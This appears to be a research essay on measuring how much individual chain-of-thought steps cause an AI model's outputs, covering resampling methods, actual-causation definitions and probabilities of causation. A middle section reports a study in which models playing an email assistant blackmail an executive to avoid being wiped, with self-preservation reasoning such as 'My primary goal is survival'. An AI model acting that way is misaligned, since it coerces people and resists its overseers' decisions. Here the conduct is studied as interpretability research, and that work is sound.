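2. We can divide the other variables into those on a route from the cause to the effect and those off it, and choose values for the variables off the route, so that (a) without the cause, the effect would not occur, and (b) with the cause, the effect would still occur, even if we reset any of the variables on the route to their actual values.
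3. The cause contains no unnecessary parts.

To test Corleone's order, we hold fixed that Turk doesn't shoot. The chief then dies if Corleone gives the order and lives if he doesn't, so the order is a cause. To make the death depend on Barzini's order, we have to suppose that Sonny doesn't shoot. Without Barzini's order the chief then lives, which satisfies (a). But Turk didn't actually shoot, and if we reset him to not shooting, the chief lives even with Barzini's order. This violates (b), so Barzini's order is not a cause.

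Fenton-Glynn extends the definition to chance by asking whether the cause raises the probability of the effect while the variables off the route stay fixed. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if there is some division of the other variables into a set Z on the route and a set W off it such that, for every subset U of Z,

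P(Y = y | do(X = x, W = w\*, U = u\*)) > P(Y = y | do(X = x′, W = w\*))

Here "do" means setting a variable by intervention, a star marks a variable's actual value, and x′ is the alternative to x. The candidate cause, together with what actually happened along the route, must make the effect more likely than it would be without the cause.

When Billy is the better backup, we hold fixed that he didn't throw. Suzy's throw then raises the chance of shattering from 0.01 (the bottle might break in some other way) to 0.5, so it is a cause. When both throw and Billy misses, we hold fixed that his rock missed and Suzy's hit, and the chance is 0.95 whether he threw or not. Likewise, once we hold fixed that the model accepted the dinner, the dinner step doesn't change the chance of rejection. In the opposite run, where the model refused the dinner and accepted the hotel, the dinner step is a cause.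 The definition therefore distinguishes the two runs, which resampling from before the step could not do.

Whether the golf shot counts as a cause still depends on the alternative it is compared with, and Fenton-Glynn favours building this contrast into the definition. In his example, a doctor gives a patient two doses of a medicine when one would have been enough. Giving two doses rather than none caused the patient to recover, but giving two rather than one did not.

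The main objection is that the result depends on which variables we include. If we leave out whether each rock hit the bottle and record only who threw, Billy's throw counts as a cause after all. Similarly, if we record only the dinner step and the rejection, the comparison is again 0.75 against 0.50. The encyclopedia raises the question of how we could know that a model includes enough variables, and there is no accepted answer.

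The definition is also demanding to test by resampling. A trace with ten intermediate findings has 1,024 possible sets of findings to hold fixed. Testing each set with and without the candidate step could require 2,048 batches of rollouts. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 385 rollouts per batch, so the total would be almost 800,000. "Do" also requires the researcher to put the findings into the text, since keeping only the rollouts where they happen to appear would undo the randomisation.

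*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) addresses the amount of computation required. In its example, a bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. A man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with better credit would still have been rejected, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was the cause.

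One normally has to search every possible set of facts to find those that reveal such a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample sets at random and average the results, which gives each candidate cause a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Random sampling can still miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. Their method also needs a causal model that can simulate the alternatives. A language model can continue any edited text, but the researcher still has to decide which passages count as variables.

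### Asking only what might have happened

Some definitions for systems with chance don't use probabilities at all. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) defines two kinds of cause for an agent whose actions can have several results. An action *certainly causes* an effect if it is an actual cause in every way the sequence of actions could have played out, and *possibly causes* it if it is an actual cause in at least one. The dinner step only possibly causes a rejection. The number of ways to check at least doubles with each uncertain action, so the paper develops a method of reasoning backwards from the effect. These definitions could be useful when a log lists an agent's actions but not their results. But we know how the expense run turned out, and want a verdict on that run.

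*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines actual causes in models where an equation can give a set of values that a variable might take. An effect counterfactually depends on an event if, had the event been different, the effect might have been different too. An event is an actual cause if the effect depends on it in the model or in some permitted simplification of the model. A simplification deletes an arrow between two variables and treats the deleted influence as unpredictable. The deletion must cut some variable off from another that it used to influence, and it must not remove any dependence that held in the actual case.

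When neither Suzy nor Billy ever misses, we can delete the arrow from Billy's rock to the bottle. Under the new equation, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw was a cause. No permitted deletion makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw. Beckers justifies these simplifications on the grounds that causal claims help people learn and communicate how a system works, and that someone who isn't sure of every detail of a model has reason to take simpler versions seriously.

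The golfer's slice and the false start are both causes under this definition. The slice is a cause because a square hit might not have gone in. The dinner step is not a cause if we give each check its own variable. Without the step, the model would still have raised no objection to the dinner, and the hotel check would have had the same result because nothing it depends on would have changed.

For a language model, that last assumption is doubtful. Every token depends on all the earlier text, so an accurate causal model would have an arrow from the dinner step to the hotel check. The hotel check might then have gone the other way without the dinner step, which makes the dinner step a cause. Step 1 of the original expense trace, which restates the claim and leaves the chance of rejection at 0.52, also becomes a cause, because the model might have approved the claim without it. As a resampling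 test, the definition would require a single rollout with a different output, and with enough rollouts a researcher could find one for almost any step. Beckers plans to extend the definition to probabilities.

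## Removing a step that the model writes again

A reasoning model may write the same thing many times. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues) reproduces a chain of thought (CoT, another name for a reasoning trace) about nine baseball players choosing ice-cream flavours. The model has to count the possible choices under certain rules and give the remainder after dividing by 1,000. It finds 2,016 choices, so the answer is 16, and then checks this answer 13 times without changing it. If a researcher deleted any one check, the model would almost certainly still answer 16.

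When a researcher removes a step and resamples, the model may write something else in its place, then return to the removed content a few sentences later. The rollout still counts as a run without the step, so resampling at only one point can understate how much the content matters.

In 20 of 100 rollouts of the expense model from the end of step 1, the next sentence mentions the missing receipt. Suppose that 40 of the other 80 mention it later. Counterfactual importance leaves out the 20 and treats all 80 as runs without the remark. But half of those 80 are the wrong runs for finding out what the model would decide if the missing receipt never came up, because the later mention is a backup, like Billy's rock.

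### Counting how often the content comes back

Macar and colleagues keep removing the content until it stays away. Their procedure for a single step is:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and let the model continue.
2. Compare every new sentence with the original step, using the same kind of similarity score as for counterfactual importance, and find the closest match.
3. If the match is above a threshold, the content has come back. Add one to the score, cut the new trace just before the matching sentence, and let the model continue from there.
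4. Stop when no new sentence is above the threshold, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

The final score is the step's *resilience*. In the expense example, the remark about the receipt reappears, immediately or later, in 60 of 100 rollouts. If its chance of returning stayed at 60% after every new cut, its resilience would average 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. In general, content that returns with probability r has an average score of r / (1 − r), ignoring the maximum. A score of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance of return, and a score of 4 to 80%.

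The score also depends on how much text follows the step. A search through 100 later sentences is more likely to find a chance match than a search through ten, so early steps will tend to look more resilient. Because the procedure goes back to the closest match, which may not be the earliest, a looser restatement can remain in the text before the new cut.

A high resilience score shows that something earlier, often the prompt, makes the model likely to produce the step's content. It doesn't show that the step is important. The expense model might keep writing that the amount is in euros, even though this has no effect on its decision.

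### Runs in which the content never returns

To measure the effect of the content, Macar and colleagues define *counterfactual++ importance*. It uses the same KL divergence as counterfactual importance, but a rollout counts as "without the step" only if neither the replacement sentence nor any later sentence resembles the original:

D(P ‖ Q), where P = the answers in rollouts where the content never appears, and Q = the answers when the step is kept

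In the expense example, this leaves 40 rollouts. Suppose 16 of them end in rejection. The chance of rejection without the remark is then 0.40 instead of 0.50. The chance with the remark is 0.60, so the difference doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the KL divergence rises fourfold, from 0.020 to 0.081 nats.

But those 40 rollouts may be unusual. Suppose that after writing something else in place of step 2, the model reads the claim strictly half the time and leniently half the time. A strict reading leads to rejection 70% of the time and a lenient one 30%, whether or not the receipt comes up. The model also mentions the receipt in 75% of strict readings and 25% of lenient ones. The 80 rollouts then look like this:

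| Reading of the claim | Receipt comes up later | Receipt never comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 21 of 30 rejected | 7 of 10 rejected |
| Lenient | 3 of 10 rejected | 9 of 30 rejected |
| Together | 24 of 40 rejected (60%) | 16 of 40 rejected (40%) |

Within each row, mentioning the receipt doesn't change the rate. The overall rate is lower in the right-hand column only because three quarters of those runs are lenient. Keeping only the runs that never mention the receipt mostly selects runs where the model was already likely to approve the claim.

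A researcher could forbid the content instead. Whenever the model writes a sentence about the receipt, the researcher discards it, draws another from the same point, and lets the model continue. In this example, half the runs would still be strict and half lenient, so the rejection rate would be 0.50. In a different example, where the later remark itself raises the chance of rejection from 0.40 to 0.60, forbidding it would lower the rate to 0.40. In both examples, ordinary rollouts would have rejection rates of 60% with the remark and 40% without it, so the researcher couldn't tell the examples apart by selection.

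The published measure selects the finished rollouts that meet the condition, rather than forbidding the content at each point. The resilience procedure is closer to forbidding it, since it goes back and redraws a sentence each time the content returns. A researcher could turn the procedure into a full ban by always going back to the earliest return and repeating this until the trace ends without the content.

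Selection also leaves little data for the most resilient steps. If only 2% of rollouts lack the content, a batch of 100 leaves about two to compare with. A ban would make every rollout usable, but where the model is nearly certain to write the content, the ban would force it to produce sentences it almost never writes.

### Blackmail and talk of survival

Macar and colleagues used these measures to study why a model might resort to blackmail. In their scenario, adapted from Anthropic research, the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The model learns from the emails that the firm will wipe Alex in about seven minutes, at 5 pm. Only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can stop this, and he is having an affair.

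The team tested two Qwen models, a version of Llama called Nemotron, and DeepSeek R1. For each, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage over someone, making a plan, or self-preservation (for example, "My primary goal is survival").

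In all four models, self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001–0.003 nats. Planning sentences scored higher, and the most important of them were hard to remove. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories.

The high score for plans is partly a result of selecting rollouts with no sentence resembling the plan. A model can hardly arrive at blackmail without writing some plan for it, so most of these rollouts were heading toward a different outcome. Banning such sentences would probably also reduce blackmail, but we can't tell from the score by how much.

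Selection probably exaggerates the effect of removing self-preservation sentences, because runs that never mention survival are likely to be milder in other ways too. The score was still close to zero. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces also hardly changed the rate of blackmail, whether or not the model had produced them at that point.

The order of the categories is more informative than the exact size of the score, which is several times smaller than the roughly 0.01 nats that noise alone tends to produce in batches of 100 rollouts. The score could fall below that level if the outcome barely varied or if the researchers smoothed the counts, but either could also lower the scores of other categories.

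In the abstract of their paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Macar and colleagues describe self-preservation sentences as "not a meaningful driver of blackmail", and they suggest elsewhere that these sentences work more like rationalisations after the fact. They are more careful in their discussion, where they call this a null finding and not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation is a motive, because their tests examine only the text, which may not match what happens inside the network. They still consider the finding suggestive, since a model that has to reason through a complicated situation will often need to write its goals down.

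The more careful reading is right, because much of the motive could remain without the sentences. Every rollout includes an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A typical plan in these traces is to threaten Kyle with exposure unless he cancels the wipe, so the plan already includes the aim of avoiding the wipe. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves both the instruction and that aim in place. To test the motive, a researcher would have to change the prompt, for example by having the firm keep Alex running, and see whether the model still used blackmail. The finding also comes from a single scenario.

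### Replacements that fit the context

In the team's comparison, mentioned earlier, inserting on-policy sentences had much larger effects than inserting off-policy ones on whether the model resorted to blackmail or, in a related scenario, whistleblowing. The team inserted sentences mainly at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. To get an on-policy sentence, the team sampled a batch of sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those close to the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan.

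The team also had the text around each insertion classified, looking at 128 characters on either side:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
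| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model responded to the sentence but kept its plan.

These immediate effects differ much less than the final decisions do. In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the plan in 62–65% of cases, almost as often as resampled ones, but barely changed the rate of blackmail. Most of those changes to the plan must have been short-lived or irrelevant to the outcome. This fits the explanation in Macar and colleagues' slides that text the model would not have written triggers error correction.

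A pasted sentence has the same effect as an identical one that the model wrote itself, so the effect depends on how well the words fit the preceding text. In one trace, the model writes that only Kyle can start the wipe and that it needs his passcode. The researchers then insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this," but the model has just reported a fact from an email, which leaves little to be unsure about, and it continues discussing the passcode. In another trace, the model writes that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." The model then drops the idea and considers writing to the board instead.

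The paper also gives that resampled sentence, after the same text, as an example of no effect. In that continuation, the model moves on to another email. One continuation is therefore not enough to classify an insertion.

The team also had an AI agent build sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled ones, so fit seems to involve more than choosing likely words. The pattern was weaker in maths problems. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

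The right kind of edit depends on the question, and a larger effect is not necessarily a more accurate one. We need an on-policy sentence to find out what the model would have done if it had had doubts at some point, because the doubt must be one it could have had there. An off-policy sentence is suitable for testing whether the model can recover from a planted error. For this kind of test, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a language model to write a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the previous steps.

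*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to stay closer to the original by having GPT-5 make small edits to a model's own reasoning, such as negations and swapped words. The edited reasoning implies the wrong answer but keeps the same style and about the same length. But a model that has reasoned correctly so far might rarely write the altered claim, so the edit may still be off-policy in content. If the answer then stays the same, either the reasoning didn't matter or the model detected the error, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

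### When the rest of the trace stays in place

Some researchers edit one step and leave all the later ones as they were. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, did this with five models on two sets of maths problems. They used only problems that a model solved with its reasoning and mostly failed without it. They edited one step at a time in four ways:

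- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with filler such as "Let me think..."
- They paraphrased it.
- They replaced the network's internal activity for that step with an average taken from ten unrelated contexts.

They then made the model answer at once and counted how many of five answers were correct.

In the vast majority of cases, no edit to a single step had a meaningful effect. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which lets the model recover the answer from the other steps. Five answers per test are too few to reveal small effects, but large ones were clearly rare.

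Keeping the later steps hides any influence that passes through them. If a researcher deleted the remark about the missing receipt but kept "so I should reject it", the model would probably still reject the claim almost every time, even if it had written that sentence only because of the remark. Resampling the later steps can detect this influence because it lets that sentence change. But the model may also write the deleted remark again, which can make the remark look unimportant in this test too.

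Nikankin and colleagues responded by removing many steps from the same trace. They first cut each trace to the shortest opening that was enough for the correct answer, which was 34–64% of the trace on average. They then deleted steps from that opening one at a time, undoing any deletion that left fewer than four correct answers out of five or made the remaining text too improbable. On average, 18–31% of the opening's steps remained, depending on the model and the problems.

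The researchers chose the order of deletion by estimating how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the network. A random order left 22–33% of the steps, only slightly more. A trace probably contains many different small sets of steps that would each be enough for the answer, so whether a given step survives may depend on which others the researcher removes first. If the expense model mentions the missing receipt twice and needs only one mention, the one the researcher tries to delete first will look dispensable, and the other will look essential. The procedure works well for finding out how little text is enough for an answer, but less well for showing which steps the answer came from in the original run.

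### Forcing a contradiction into the trace

Redundancy and self-correction are a particular problem for tests that treat an unchanged answer as evidence of sham reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) proposes such a test for AI agents. Another model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, and the agent continues from there. A judge then scores how similar the new answer is to the old one, from 0 to 1. The agent's *faithfulness* is 1 minus this score. If the edit was strong and the answers are still very similar, the test records a violation, which Khanzadeh calls *causal decoupling*.

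Khanzadeh applied this to an agent based on GPT-4o, always contradicting its first step:

| Type of question | Average faithfulness | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Maths | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change. Its final answer barely changed, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that the traces are "reasoning theater" and that the agent answers such questions from what it learned in training.

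The conclusion may be true of some well-known facts, but the test doesn't establish it. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view, and counts this as a failure of faithfulness. But an agent that corrects a false premise in writing may be using its reasoning to reach the answer. To check whether it is, a researcher could compare runs where the trace corrects the edit with runs where it never mentions the contradiction. They could also make the agent answer immediately after the edit, before it can correct anything.

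The results for maths are also hard to interpret. The test compares one original answer with one new answer, and it has no control in which the agent reruns from the unedited step. Some of the answers may therefore have changed because of ordinary sampling.

The numbers don't fit together well. The set-up describes 500 queries, but the overall violation rate of 0.767 comes from 30 traces. Thirty traces can't produce the three percentages in the table either, because 96% requires at least 23 traces, 92% at least 12 and 20% at least five, for a total of at least 40.

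## From many reruns to the one run: how probable is it that the step was necessary?

Suppose a researcher has avoided all these problems and knows the exact rates for the expense claim. The model rejects it 60% of the time after the remark about the missing receipt and 50% of the time after a remark with a different meaning. The employee is asking about one rejection. Given that the model wrote the remark and rejected the claim, what is the probability that it would have approved the claim without the remark? The ten-point difference doesn't determine this probability, and more reruns from the same two prefixes won't either.

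### Effects of causes and causes of effects

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) separates two questions about taking aspirin for a headache. In the first, Ann has a headache and wants to know whether aspirin would help. This is a question about the *effects of causes*, and a large randomised trial can answer it. In the paper's example, 30% of people like Ann recover with aspirin and 12% recover without it.

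Later, Ann has taken the aspirin and her headache has gone. Now she wonders whether the aspirin cured it, which is a question about the *causes of effects*. She knows that both events happened and is unsure only how they are related. No trial can show her that, because of the fundamental problem that Holland described.

A resampling test is a trial of this sort. A company can use one to learn how often its model would reject claims if the company stopped the model from remarking on receipts. The employee's question, however, is about the causes of an effect.

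### Deriving the bounds

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, work with three quantities that Pearl had defined earlier. For the expense claim they are:

- The *probability of necessity* (PN): given that the model wrote the remark and rejected the claim, the probability that it would have approved the claim without the remark.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS): given that the model wrote something else and approved the claim, the probability that it would have rejected the claim with the remark.
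- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS): the probability that a run would end in rejection with the remark and in approval without it, whichever the model actually writes.

All three assume that there is a fact about how each run would have ended in the other case, which Lewis denied where chance is genuine. If we grant the assumption, we can sort the possible runs from the end of step 1 by both endings. Let b be the share that the model would reject only with the remark. The known rates then fix the rest of the table:

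| | Approved without the remark | Rejected without the remark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected with the remark | b | 0.60 − b | 0.60 |
| Approved with the remark | 0.50 − b | b − 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so b, which is the PNS, must be between 0.10 and 0.50. To get the PN, we keep only the runs rejected with the remark, which are the top row, and divide b by 0.60, so the PN lies between 1/6 and 5/6. The PS is b divided by 0.50, so it lies between 0.20 and 1.

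In general, if p₁ is the chance of the output with the step and p₀ the chance without it,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are *sharp*, meaning nobody can improve them without further data or assumptions. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) therefore calls the remaining uncertainty irreducible. More rollouts give better estimates of p₁ and p₀ but leave b unknown.

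Dividing by 0.60 requires the runs in which the model actually wrote the remark to be a fair sample of the whole table. This is a strong assumption in medicine, because people who choose a drug may respond to it differently from people who avoid it. The sampler's random draw guarantees that the assumption holds for the remark.

### Two mechanisms that no rerun can tell apart

Both extremes are possible. Imagine that everything random after step 2 comes from a single number U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With the remark, the model rejects the claim if U is below 0.60. There are many ways to get a 50% rejection rate without the remark, and two of them are:

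- *Aligned*: the model rejects the claim if U is below 0.50.
- *Opposed*: the model rejects the claim if U is 0.50 or above.

| Value of U | With the remark | Without it, aligned | Without it, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | Reject | Reject | Approve |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| 0.60 to 1 | Approve | Approve | Reject |

The employee's run included the remark and ended in rejection, so its U was below 0.60. Under the aligned mechanism, the remark was necessary only if U was between 0.50 and 0.60. Given that U was below 0.60, the probability of this is 0.10 / 0.60, or 1/6. Under the opposed mechanism, the remark was necessary if U was below 0.50, which has a probability of 0.50 / 0.60, or 5/6, under the same condition.

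A researcher who reruns the model draws a new U each time. Under either mechanism, 60% of the rollouts with the remark and 50% of those without it end in rejection, so the researcher can't tell the mechanisms apart even after a million draws. The mechanisms differ only in their *coupling*, the rule that pairs endings from runs that include the remark with endings from runs that don't. If the run without the remark used a separate random number, the PN would be exactly 0.50, because the new number would lead to approval half the time regardless of U.

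The opposed mechanism, in which the same luck that leads to rejection in one case leads to approval in the other, is less contrived than it looks. Something similar happens in medicine whenever a treatment helps some people and harms others. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) describes a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. The medicine might help one child in three and do nothing for the rest, in which case there is a 1 in 2 chance that a healthy child who took it is healthy because of it. Or it might help two in three and make the remaining third ill, in which case every healthy child who took it is healthy because of it.

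### When the rates are equal

Now suppose that the rejection rate is 0.50 both with and without the step. The general formula then allows any PN from 0 to 1. If the model rejects the claim when U is below 0.50 in both cases, the step never matters and the PN is 0. If it rejects the claim when U is below 0.50 with the step and when U is above 0.50 without it, every rejection and every approval depends on the step, and the PN is 1. Values in between are also possible. If the model rejects the claim when U is below 0.50 with the step and when U is between k and k + 0.50 without it, for k from 0 to 0.50, the PN is 2k, so a k of 0.20 gives 0.40.

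A null result in a resampling test is therefore compatible with complete dependence in the run under investigation. Suppose the researcher replaces step 1 of the expense trace, the restatement of the claim, with some other opening and the rejection rate stays at 0.52. The PN of step 1 could still be as high as 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92.

The rates narrow down the PN more when the output is closer to certain. If rejection has a 99% chance with or without a step, at most 1% of runs would end in approval without the step, so the PN can't exceed about 0.01. The repeated checks in the baseball problem are probably like this, since the model would almost certainly still have answered 16 if any one of them had been removed.

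The range is also narrow when the step makes the output nearly certain, whatever the chance without it. After "so I should reject it", the chance of rejection is 0.98. The three possible rates without that sentence, which depended on how often the model writes it, give these bounds:

| Chance of rejection without step 3 | Lowest PN | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
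| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

So reruns can nearly settle the employee's question for step 3, but they leave the answer for step 2 very uncertain. If a step makes the output certain, the PN is exactly 1 − p₀.

### Assuming that the step never prevents the output

The bottom right cell of the table of endings contains the runs that the model would approve with the remark but reject without it. If there are none, b is exactly 0.10 and the PN is exactly 1/6. This assumption is called *monotonicity*, and in epidemiology "no prevention", because it says that exposure to a hazard never protects anyone. Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl show that

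PN = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀ / p₁

which is also the lower bound without the assumption. Epidemiologists often call this quantity the attributable fraction.

Monotonicity is sometimes reasonable. For example, it is hard to see how being hit by a bus could prevent a broken leg. But data can't confirm it, because it concerns pairs of outcomes that can't be observed together. Dawid, Musio and Murtas point out that a trial could refute it by finding that the treatment lowers the overall rate, but that a higher rate with the treatment would not settle the question. They think the assumption may be too strong even for aspirin.

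This assumption is harder to defend for a sentence in a trace. A remark about a missing receipt will often count against the claim, but in some runs it might lead the model to note that the policy exempts small amounts, or to find the receipt in a second attachment. The remark also replaces what the model would otherwise have written, which may have been a worse complaint.

Rollouts can sometimes show that the assumption is false. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of the replacements for step 2 lead to rejection 80% of the time and the other half 20%. In cases where the replacement would have come from the 80% group, the remark lowers the chance of rejection from 80% to 60%, so it must have prevented a rejection in at least 20% of those cases.

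### The doubling rule

The lower bound for the PN is 1 − p₀ / p₁. If a step at least doubles the chance of the output, p₀ / p₁ is at most 1/2, and the PN is at least 1/2. Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more probable than not, so this arithmetic has long been used in law, where p₁ / p₀ is called the *relative risk*.

Schachtman Law's blog post *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 American ruling about a nerve disorder in people who had received the swine flu vaccine. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, any given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine, and the plaintiff had met the burden of proof. This inference is valid if the data are good and free of confounding. Tian and Pearl call it a conservative reading of the legal standard, because the PN may be well above its lower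 bound.

Some courts have also applied the converse of the rule and required a doubling of risk. Schachtman Law cites a federal appeals court that held in 2009 that Texas law requires a doubling to prove causation, and quotes a ruling that under California law such statistics are useful to a jury only if the relative risk exceeds 2. This requirement doesn't follow from the arithmetic, since the remark about the receipt has a relative risk of 1.2 and its PN could be 5/6.

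Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that treating the attributable fraction as the probability of causation is one of the most common mistakes expert witnesses make, and that it has entered judicial precedents. Schachtman Law replies that such objections may be true but the burden of proof stays with the proponent, and lists scientists who have endorsed the rule. The reply is reasonable as a point about burden of proof. A plaintiff who can show only a relative risk of 1.5 has established a PN of at least 1/3, which isn't enough. But a defendant can't cite the same figure as evidence that the exposure probably made no difference.

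From the rates alone, the employee can't show that the remark probably made the difference to the expense claim, and the company can't show that it probably didn't. The remark could hardly double the rejection rate in any case, since the model rejects half of such runs without it. Dawid, Musio and Murtas end their paper by sympathizing with a judge who has to decide a case when the best available conclusion is that the probability is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

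Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise another difficulty, which would remain even if we knew the PN exactly. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five. The radiation may have given six men leukaemia and had no effect on the other 18, or it may have brought every case forward by five years. Either way, six of the 24 would not have had leukaemia within the 20 years without the exposure, so what Greenland and Robins call the *excess fraction* is 0.25. The *etiologic fraction* is the proportion of cases to which the radiation contributed, which is 0.25 on the first account but 1 on the second. Without strong biological assumptions, we can estimate only the excess fraction.

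They also describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, although the shell would have killed him anyway. Even an exact PN would not identify the cause in this or other cases of preemption, because the effect would have occurred without it.

### What other data can add

Medical researchers can narrow the range by combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Tian and Pearl invent a trial in which 16 of 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. The trial alone gives a PN of at least 0.125. Among 2,000 people free to choose, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, and 28 of the 1,000 who refuse it die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. The deaths among the refusers account for all 28, so both people who died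 after taking the drug would have lived without it, and the PN is 1.

Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation*, calculate the expected gain from such records and find that it is largest when both rates are near one half. In their invented vaccine study, the records narrow the bounds on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from 0.05 and 0.52 to 0.33 and 0.41.

The expense model's rates are also near one half, but records of its ordinary runs don't narrow the bounds. The patients' choices were informative because they reflected something about the patients, whereas the model's choice at step 2 reflects only a random number. If we put the overall rejection rate of 0.52 into Tian and Pearl's formula for combined data, the lower bound is again (0.52 − 0.50) / 0.12 = 1/6, and the upper bound is still 5/6.

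Covariates, which are characteristics that affect how someone responds, are more promising. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) calculates the bounds separately within groups, such as age groups, and then combines them. The combined bounds are often narrower, even when the characteristic doesn't influence who gets the treatment. Rollouts from one prefix are identical before the step, but they differ in what the model writes when it doesn't write the remark.

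Sorting the replacements by how often they lead to rejection, 80% or 20% of the time, narrows the range for the PN. In runs where the harsher kind would have come up, b is between 0 and 0.20. In runs where the milder kind would have, b is between 0.40 and 0.60. Each kind makes up half the total, so b is between 0.20 and 0.40 overall, and the PN is between 1/3 and 2/3 instead of 1/6 and 5/6. This requires no new rollouts, only a way to sort the old ones, but it assumes that the random numbers that pick the replacement are independent of those that pick the later text. If every replacement either always or never led to rejection, the PN would be exactly 1/2.

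Looking at what happened between the cause and the effect can also help. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio study chains in which each event affects only the next. If we observe every link, the probability that the first event was necessary for the last is the product of the corresponding probabilities for each link. In their example, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and the fall of each raises the chance that the next falls from 0.005 to 0.995. Someone knocks over the first domino, and the last is later found lying down. The probability that the first fall caused the last is at least 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this minimum only to 0.463, because its fall was almost certain anyway. Learning that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. If the middle domino is still standing, the minimum drops to 0.

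In the expense trace, the model wrote "so I should reject it" (step 3) between the remark and the rejection. Suppose that it writes such a sentence 60% of the time after the remark, and rejects only 3% of claims without one. For the rejection rate without the remark to be 0.50, it must write one about 49.5% of the time when the remark is missing. The PN is between 0.175 and 0.842 for the link from the remark to step 3, and between 0.969 and 0.990 for the link from step 3 to the output. Multiplying them gives a range from 0.17 to 0.83, almost the same as before. Observing step 3 barely narrows the range because step 3 almost determines the output, and most of the uncertainty is about whether the remark was necessary for step 3.

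The product rule also requires the remark to affect the output only through step 3. This is doubtful, because the remark is still in the prefix when the model writes the output. A researcher can check this by replacing the remark, keeping step 3, and seeing whether the rejection rate stays at 0.98.

Dawid and colleagues prove that evidence of this kind can rule a cause out but generally can't establish one with certainty. Political scientists call the first sort of evidence a *hoop test*, which a hypothesis must pass to survive, and the second a *smoking gun*. In the claim for the hotel and the dinner, the hypothesis that the dinner step was necessary fails a hoop test. The rates of 0.75 and 0.50 put the PN of the dinner step between 1/3 and 2/3. But the trace records that the dinner passed its check, and a dinner that passes can't lead to rejection. If the hotel check would have gone the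 same way without the dinner step, the PN for that run is 0.

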